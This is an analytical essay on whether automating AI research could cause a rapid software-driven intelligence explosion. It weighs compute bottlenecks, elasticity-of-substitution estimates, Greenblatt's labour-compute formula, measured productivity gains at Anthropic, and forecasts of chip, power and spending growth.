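The headline probabilities depend mostly on this initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all progress, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. A company would achieve that in one year if software steadily improved at six times its recent pace. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60 per cent chance that it is at least 6 times, and a 17 per cent chance that it reaches the 20 times needed for ten years of progress in one year. These are almost the same as the forecast's probabilities, so over one year the cases in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out the cases in which it slows. The feedback loop still matters, because without it the initial pace would fade as ideas got harder to find.

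The forecast therefore depends less on whether r is slightly above 1 than on how much 900 times the labour would speed up research on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1, which sets no limit on how fast progress can go, while critics expect there to be a limit.

In the simulation, the process ends because there is a limit to how good software can get on a given amount of hardware. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit. With their middle values, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after which progress slows and eventually stops.

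One estimate of how far AI software can improve before reaching its limit compares AI with people. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations, while training the first automated researcher will take perhaps 10²⁸, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. By the same estimate, software could then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, since the brain learns from little data for its size and spends most of its time on things unrelated to AI research.

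Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these figures are mostly guesswork. The total gains would also far exceed any that researchers have measured. In one of the best-documented cases, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 100-fold in three years, while even the low end of the range is a million-fold gain. Returns could fall long before software reached any such limit, and one reason Davidson and Houlden give is that further gains might need huge experiments that the available chips couldn't run.

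## The case that more hardware is required

Researchers who expect a compute bottleneck point out that machine learning is an empirical subject. Theory rarely shows in advance whether a new training method will work, so someone has to test it, and tests take compute. Automated researchers could waste less compute by choosing better experiments and stopping failures early. Once that waste was gone, progress would depend on how many experiments the hardware could run, and adding more researchers would help little.

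Progress on a fixed stock of chips would also slow over time, because ideas would get harder to find and each improvement would need more experiments than the last.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in 2025, argues that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is unlikely. Erdil and Barnett accept that one would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were all that AI research needed. But they think research probably needs experiments as well, in which case any acceleration would last only until companies had to get more chips. AI could also speed up the supply of chips, but only after spreading through the chip industry and probably through much of the economy that supplies it. Davidson responds to their article in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, where he sets out the sceptics'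 case before arguing against it.

### Signs that progress depends on compute

Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. Erdil and Barnett take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they say it can't show how far researchers could replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have also doubled or tripled each year, so the fast efficiency gains could also be a sign that progress depends on labour.

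Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, and later AI coding tools, had already automated much of the routine work of research without dramatically speeding up science. This suggests that speeding up one part of research does little while the other parts stay slow. But the slow part could have been human judgement rather than compute. The observation also dates from early 2025, when AI did much less of the work than it does now.

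In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference, even by combining more efficient methods of their own, methods copied from the leaders, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Part of the reason is that testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of compute. Many of the most important ideas of recent years, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

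Those companies also had some of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. No company has yet had a thousand times as much research labour as its rivals, so the comparison can't show whether that much labour would make up for having only a tenth of their compute.

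### The production function and its ceiling

Economists describe the relationship between inputs and output with a production function. The one that both sides use here assumes that the elasticity of substitution is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 5 means software improves five times as fast as now. The weight α measures how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. Davidson sets it to 0.5, which means that 1 per cent more of either compute or labour would speed up progress by about half a per cent.

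The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α · L^(1−α), and output has no ceiling.

Suppose ρ is −0.4, compute stays at 1, and labour grows 1,000-fold. Then L^ρ is 1,000^(−0.4), or 0.063. The sum in the brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.063 = 0.53. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives a Y of 4.9, so progress is about five times as fast.

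As labour grows further, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only α is left in the brackets. Y therefore approaches an upper limit of α^(1/ρ), which is 0.5^(−2.5) or about 5.7. The table gives the pace of progress for other values of ρ, with compute fixed and α at 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
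| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Ten times the labour makes progress two to three times as fast in every row, so a company that had increased its research labour tenfold would struggle to tell whether its ceiling was 4 or 1,000.

A low ceiling would undermine the forecasts of a fast explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software had to improve at six times its recent pace to fit three years of AI progress into one. With ρ at −0.4, even unlimited labour would fall just short of that pace.

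At the ceiling, extra researchers would no longer help, so diminishing returns would slow progress even if the returns to research effort (r) were above 1. Suppose r is 1.5, no effort is duplicated, and labour is so abundant that progress starts at the ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.59 times as long as the one before, and progress would be back to today's pace once efficiency had grown about 13-fold. If r were 0.8, this would happen after a fourfold gain.

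These figures are close to Erdil and Barnett's claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett didn't publish a derivation, and Davidson was unsure how they had reached that conclusion. Even with the bottleneck, progress would briefly speed up. If efficiency doubles every six months at today's pace, the 13-fold gain would take about 11 months instead of 22.

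### Where the figure of 0.7 comes from

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (buildings and equipment) at about 0.7, so if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers use about 7 per cent more capital per worker.

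The two economists used the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, to compare plants in the same industry across areas with different wages. Plants in high-wage areas used more capital per worker, but not enough to offset the higher wages. This implied an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single plant. When wages rise, customers also switch to goods from plants that rely more on machines, and adding this effect gives the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole.

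In the journal version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021) lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7. That strengthens the sceptics' case, because an elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1 and a ceiling of only twice today's pace. At 0.7 the ceiling is 5. (Rounding ρ to −0.4 gives the slightly higher figure in the table.)

But economists disagree about whether labour and capital are complements. Oberfield and Raval list estimates for whole economies as high as 1.6, which would mean no ceiling. Most of the estimates they list are below 1, but the range is too wide to treat 0.7 as settled, even for factories.

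### Whether factories are a good guide to AI research

Most of Davidson's replies to the sceptics are reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in manufacturing. He points out that economists usually estimate this elasticity from data in which labour per unit of capital varies by a factor of about two. Automating AI research could increase labour by a factor of thousands or millions while the number of chips stays the same.

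Oberfield and Raval's method supports this objection. Their elasticity describes how manufacturers respond to a small change in relative prices, and they don't assume or derive any formula for the sector's output. The ceilings depend on the untested assumption that the elasticity stays the same however lopsided the inputs become. The objection makes the ceilings less certain but doesn't show that they are too low, since substitution might get harder as researchers run out of ways to save compute.

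#### More time to adjust

Davidson also expects substitution to get easier over time, as firms find new ways to use extra workers. Economists often get good results by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 over the long run.

The manufacturing estimate already allows for some of this adjustment. Wages in high-wage areas tend to stay high for a decade or more, so plants there have had years to adapt, yet the elasticity is still below 1. But comparing plants at one point in time leaves out new technology that becomes available everywhere. When Oberfield and Raval add such technology to their model, the elasticity moves closer to 1 but does not exceed it.

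That result supports Davidson's view more than the sceptics'. An elasticity of 0.9 still implies a ceiling, but one about 500 times today's pace, so a company could speed up a great deal before the ceiling mattered. How long the adjustment would take in AI research is harder to answer. Davidson's guess of days or weeks would be too short if AI systems had to run experiments to test new ways of working.

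#### Smarter and faster workers

Economists' estimates reflect what happens when firms use more workers, whereas automated researchers would also get smarter and think faster. Oberfield and Raval do allow for ordinary differences in skill, because they measure a plant's labour by its wage bill, so a worker who earns twice as much as another counts as two. That may be reasonable on a production line, but a very good researcher can have an idea that a hundred average ones would miss.

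Davidson cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. That would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 even if the company didn't add researchers or make them think faster, so either the guesses are too high or the ceiling is too low for AI research. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the elasticity of 0.7, they are about AI research.

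#### Ceilings that look too low

Davidson gives more weight to the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he doubts any ceiling below 30-fold. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited labour, he expects large gains from better ideas, smaller experiments and improvements to every part of the software. Factories have fewer such options, since a company that makes washing machines, for example, can't learn much by running a tiny version of its factory.

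If Davidson is right, ρ must be above about −0.3, which rules out the manufacturing estimate. But his argument depends on a judgement about how fast research could go on fixed hardware, which sceptics dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on that speed.

He also gives an extreme example in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. In principle, labour could therefore replace compute without limit. In practice, AI researchers themselves run on chips, and they would need far more chips to do the arithmetic this way than to run the experiment.

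#### Cheaper experiments

The strongest reply is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If K is the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, each doubling of efficiency doubles K and therefore the ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating even if labour and experiments were strong complements, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

Chan and colleagues conclude that if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion. They also conclude that nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

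### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

The ceilings also depend on today's balance of labour and compute. Imagine a company with as many chips as OpenAI but only one researcher, who thinks slowly. If it applied the same values of α and ρ to its own position, it would conclude that unlimited labour could make its progress only about six times as fast. But a real AI company with thousands of researchers must already progress far more than six times as fast as this one. The one-researcher company's mistake would be setting α at 0.5 when it was obviously short of labour and had more chips than it could use.

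Real companies could also be out of balance, in either direction. With ρ at −0.4, reducing α, the weight on compute, from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 56, while increasing it to 0.8 lowers the ceiling to 1.7. The choice of α therefore matters about as much as the choice of ρ, though the debate has mostly been about ρ.

Companies pay very high salaries to attract the best researchers, and the researchers they have still ask for more compute, which suggests that neither input is plentiful. Spending gives a rough idea of the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its weight. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceiling would be 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and about 8, instead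 of 32, at ρ = −0.2.

The history of AI spending is evidence against the view that automating AI research requires more hardware. Compute has become much cheaper, and companies' stocks of it have grown far faster than their research staff. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become the scarce input, and compute's share of company budgets should have shrunk. Instead, compute has become their largest expense. This is hard to reconcile with strong complementarity, unless the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

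### Davidson's estimate

After weighing these points, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. In his view, differences within this range matter little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But they seem to matter sooner, since the table shows that with 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast as today at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

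His 10 to 40 per cent estimate for the chance of a software intelligence explosion already allows for compute bottlenecks. The estimate covers only gains of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. If efficiency now triples each year, software would have to improve at more than ten times its present pace for the whole year. A ceiling of 5.7 would rule that out, even if ideas didn't get harder to find.

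Because the definition sets a high bar, the remaining 60 to 90 per cent includes cases in which progress still accelerates rapidly. A 1,000-fold gain in a year would fall short of the definition, yet it equals more than six years of software progress at the present rate. Davidson calls his numbers very tentative and says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch AI about the conclusion. His later work with Houlden is further from the sceptics and assumes that ρ is exactly 0. Forethought contrasts its forecast of at least several tenfold gains in efficiency with Erdil and Barnett's doubt that an explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain.

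### Limits that the formula leaves out

Even if automated researchers needed few experiments, the methods they found might work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of the model, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the compute used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Research could continue at full speed, but the models wouldn't improve until the company bought more chips.

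Some evidence supports a milder version of this. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pre-training efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. On fixed hardware, researchers would have reason to look for different methods, and the record so far can't show how many exist.

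Time could also limit research, even for a company with plenty of chips. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to try changes and learn from the results before making more. AI experiments also consist of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner.

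A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work without repeating it. They could do this more easily than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly they get better at working in parallel. If this ability grows as fast as the number of researchers, the need to divide up work doesn't hold back an explosion. If it grows more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or progress could speed up and then settle at a steady rate. Work on measuring how fast this ability grows has barely begun.

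## The case that compute slows progress without stopping it

A third group of researchers expects limited hardware to reduce the benefit of extra research labour, but sees no fixed point at which more labour stops helping. On this view, labour and compute matter about equally, and researchers who worked ten times as fast on the same chips would speed up software progress several times, but by much less than ten times.

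### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put numbers on this view in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026):

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and software progress is the pace of improvement at a given moment. Labour is the labour speed-up, meaning how many times faster the company's researchers work with AI help than without it. If the company keeps the same chips, a tenfold labour speed-up makes software progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Doubling the pace takes a labour speed-up of 2^(1/0.55), which by coincidence is also about 3.5.

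The exponents add up to 1 because if everyone at the company worked X times faster and had X times the compute for experiments, the whole process would run X times faster. The split between labour and compute is a judgement. Greenblatt also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give quite different results.

| Labour speed-up, with compute fixed | Software progress at exponent 0.3 | At 0.55 | At 0.7 |
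|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 30 times | 2.8 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 45 | 126 |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about 30 times, so the last row extends it well past that.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than software progress, because larger training runs also contribute to it. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of overall progress to software. On that estimate, a fourfold labour speed-up makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times. With the other two exponents, doubling the pace would take a labour speed-up of 3.7 or 21 times.

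### Why extra labour would keep helping

The formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, the borderline between complements and substitutes. Each doubling of the labour speed-up makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, with no upper limit. Progress ten times as fast as today's requires a labour speed-up of 66, and progress a hundred times as fast requires one of more than 4,000.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that there is no nearby ceiling. An ordinary AI company has 4,000 employees and a year to work. A slow version has the same total compute but only a week, 800 employees, and nobody better than the median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company could match the slow one's entire progress in a tenth of the year or less. An automated version has 50 years and 200,000 employees, all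 of them world-class. That step up is about as large as the one from the slow company to the ordinary one, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold.

A sceptic can accept that much less labour would greatly slow progress, yet deny that much more labour would speed it up to the same degree. Each step in the thought experiment is equivalent to speeding up labour about 160 times, before counting the quality of the staff. Under the sceptics' formula, with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, dividing labour by 160 would make progress 38 times slower, while multiplying it by 160 would make progress only 4 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this asymmetry with farming, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin a wheat crop but a hundred times the usual amount wouldn't improve it much.

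They reply that today's companies would have to be, by coincidence, right at the point where extra labour stops mattering. They also point out that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, which makes it hard to believe that labour and compute are in balance only within a narrow range. This growth is weaker evidence if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments rather than total compute.

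### When the company also buys chips

Companies are adding hardware. If a company triples its R&D compute while its researchers become ten times as fast, the formula gives software progress 5.8 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times if its compute stayed the same.

Faster researchers also give a company a reason to buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company would want to scale up R&D compute in proportion to the labour speed-up. Under the formula, an extra chip adds 2.1 times as much progress after a fourfold labour speed-up as it did before. If the company also quadruples its compute, progress becomes four times as fast.

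Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied the formula to the near future in a July 2026 note on Anthropic. Kwa calculates that with compute tripling every year, hardware alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour speed-up reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. That figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, which would absorb part of the gain. Compute for experiments has grown quickly for years, but software progress has not sped up by close to 1.6 times a year.

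### Working faster and having more workers

Labour in Greenblatt's formula means the speed at which employees work. A tenfold speed-up is as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings ten times as fast. Having ten times as many employees helps much less, because they duplicate one another's work and can't do every step in parallel. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the speed-up as a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched such a speed-up by hiring any number of people.

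Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment roughly converts growth in a company's staff into an equivalent increase in how fast the staff work. For growth from 800 to 4,000 people, they raise the factor by which staff increases to the power 0.7. From 4,000 to 200,000 they use 0.3, because large teams are harder to use well. A tenfold increase in staff is therefore equivalent to staff working 2 to 5 times as fast, and makes software progress 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast.

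This makes the head counts of automated researchers less impressive. If a million AI researchers working at human speed replaced a staff of 3,000, the workforce would be 333 times as large, but by the same conversion software progress on fixed chips would be only 2.6 to 9 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the AI researchers also thought faster than people or had better ideas.

### Why staff report larger gains than the company sees

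In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff who used its Mythos Preview model estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold labour speed-up was very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the labour speed-up was 1.55 times, which would make overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast. If he had believed the fourfold figure, he would have cut his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to 1.3 years away.

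Part of the difference may come from what people have in mind when they answer. An employee may be estimating how much longer this week's tasks would have taken without AI. But without AI, the employee would have skipped many of them. Suppose a researcher finishes in 40 hours what would take 160 hours by hand, and 100 of those 160 hours are extra charts and checks worth a tenth as much per hour as the core work. The researcher has done four times as much work, but its value equals 70 hours of core work by hand, or 1.75 times the value of 40 hours.

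METR (2026) found a gap of this kind in a survey of technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

A controlled test avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since the comparison was with another AI model. But this was one engineering task with a clear measure of success, and much research has no fixed task and no quick way to check the result.

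Even when a speed-up in engineering is measured accurately, it speeds up overall AI progress by less, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12-fold by November 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress three times as fast, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at about twice the previous year's. Cotra still finds a speed-up of around 10-fold believable, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

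### What eight times as much code implies

In a note, Kwa tries to infer the labour speed-up from output instead of opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If code and other work matter equally, and there is no limit to the gains from more of either, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

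This result barely changes if code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are fairly strong complements, researchers with fast coding tools would move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. The time this frees brings the total speed-up to 2.75. If code is instead a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast, for a total speed-up of 2.9. Allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress 1.65 times as fast.

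Kwa lists several ways the estimate could be too high:

- AI may use more lines for the same function. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers the speed-up to about 2.
- Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR had AI build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project.
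- Researchers may spend too much time on code because AI has made it fun. In the same trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

Kwa thinks it less likely that AI is speeding up only a small, unimportant part of coding, or that infrequent contributors have dropped out of the average.

The timing of the increase is some evidence that longer code isn't the main cause. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start. The estimate could also be too low, since AI probably helps with more than coding. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 3.2 times.

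Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. These modest corrections would remove most of the gain that Kwa infers, leaving roughly 2.7 times as much useful code and a speed-up of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess in April.

Kwa expects the pace of research to double at a labour speed-up of about 3.5, and treats that as the point where Anthropic would reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But the threshold concerns overall progress, including gains from larger training runs, so Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 is the better match.

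### Objections from the other two views

Both sides can object that the exponents are guesses, but spending gives a loose check. The 2024 estimate that salaries are a third of development costs implies that companies spend half as much on researchers as on compute, which suggests that extra staff contribute about half as much as extra chips. That fits an exponent of 0.55 for speed if the exponent for converting staff into speed is 0.41, which is within the range Greenblatt and Lifland use, but other combinations would fit equally well. Company data haven't settled the shape of the formula either. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the production function to data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 and got conflicting results.

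People who think existing hardware is enough can accept nearly the same formula, which Davidson and Houlden also use. They object to treating compute as a fixed limit, because better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Greenblatt doesn't rule out a fast outcome either. If full automation made software progress more than 20 times as fast, he and Lifland would find it hard to see how AI could make less than three years' worth of progress in the following year.

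Sceptics object to using a constant exponent when labour grows a thousandfold. A formula with a ceiling can give almost the same results for small increases in labour. With Greenblatt's weights and ρ at −0.4, a fourfold labour speed-up makes software progress 1.9 times as fast, compared with 2.1 in his version. The errors in today's measurements are much larger than that difference. At a thousandfold, the formula with a ceiling gives 6, compared with 45 in his version.

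## Whether automating research first requires larger training runs

AI models can't yet do AI research unaided, although by Anthropic's measure they led about a quarter of the company's R&D work in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, tried tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

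So far companies have added hardware and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. If automating AI research requires larger training runs, when it happens depends on how fast companies can add chips.

### How fast compute is growing

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, as You calculated in November 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

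Compute can grow faster or slower than spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, so a company that triples its spending in a year could get about 4.5 times as much compute. Shortages reduce how much compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

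The table collects Epoch AI's estimates of how fast different quantities are growing.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used for the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6 times |
| Raw computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 times |
| Total stock of AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
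| Length of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 times |

The largest known training runs have recently grown more slowly than the long-run rate of 5 times a year. In mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, still held the record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Our World in Data now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶. That is 1.9 times Grok 4's total after 14 months, while growth at the long-run rate would have made it about 6.5 times. The true record could be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Still, GPT-6 Astra's top ranking fits Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that OpenAI would return to larger runs after GPT-5.

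### Why capacity for agents grows faster than raw compute

A language model handles a request in two stages. First it processes all the input at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's weights (its internal numbers) from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights once. The rack can use one reading to serve many users at once, but it has to read each user's stored text separately. Agents work with long files and records of their earlier steps, so memory speed often limits them more than arithmetic speed.

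Memory has been improving faster than arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the world's capacity for running agents with an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. This capacity grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute, meaning arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, grew 2.6-fold. Capacity may not keep growing faster than arithmetic. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, and expected arithmetic, with its slower growth, to become the limit in the long run.

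If Li's two rates held for another two years, the world's chips could run 21 times as many agents but do only about 7 times as much arithmetic. Hardware for training and experiments would run short before hardware for running automated researchers, unless customers used the extra capacity. They might, since the number of tokens AI services process has been growing about tenfold a year.

### What could slow the growth

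#### Chips and memory

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the total stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate too. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are still growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

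Leading AI companies can, for a while, increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using about 80 per cent within five years. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold each year, they would need all of it after about three and a half years.

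The supply of chip-making equipment is slower to expand. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In an analyst's forecast carried by the brokerage Longport, ASML's output rises from about 70 machines a year to barely 100 by 2030. Chipmakers could still produce much more AI compute with those machines by improving chip designs and making fewer chips for phones. In the same forecast, memory accounts for about 30 per cent of big technology companies' capital spending in 2026. The fast memory that AI chips use takes up four times as much silicon as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less silicon for other products.

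#### Power and construction

A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies have to start now on most of the large sites they want by the end of 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power supply would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, compared with a factor of 3 each year in 2024 and 2025. Its compute would grow faster than its power supply because newer chips do more computation per watt.

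The largest single sites may fall behind their earlier trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record-holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but the trend would predict about 6 million by then. Another site could overtake Hyperion, and a company can spread a training run over several sites.

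#### Money

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five biggest American data-centre builders would spend more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

Money probably isn't the immediate limit for the leading AI developers. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, draws this conclusion from Anthropic's expansion. Revenue is also growing quickly. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion.

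Growth gets harder once those developers use most of the world's chips. If each dollar buys 49 per cent more compute every year, the world would have to spend 2.7 times as much on chips each year for the developers to keep quadrupling their compute. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It suggests that compute growth at the leading companies could slow around 2029, though the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat.

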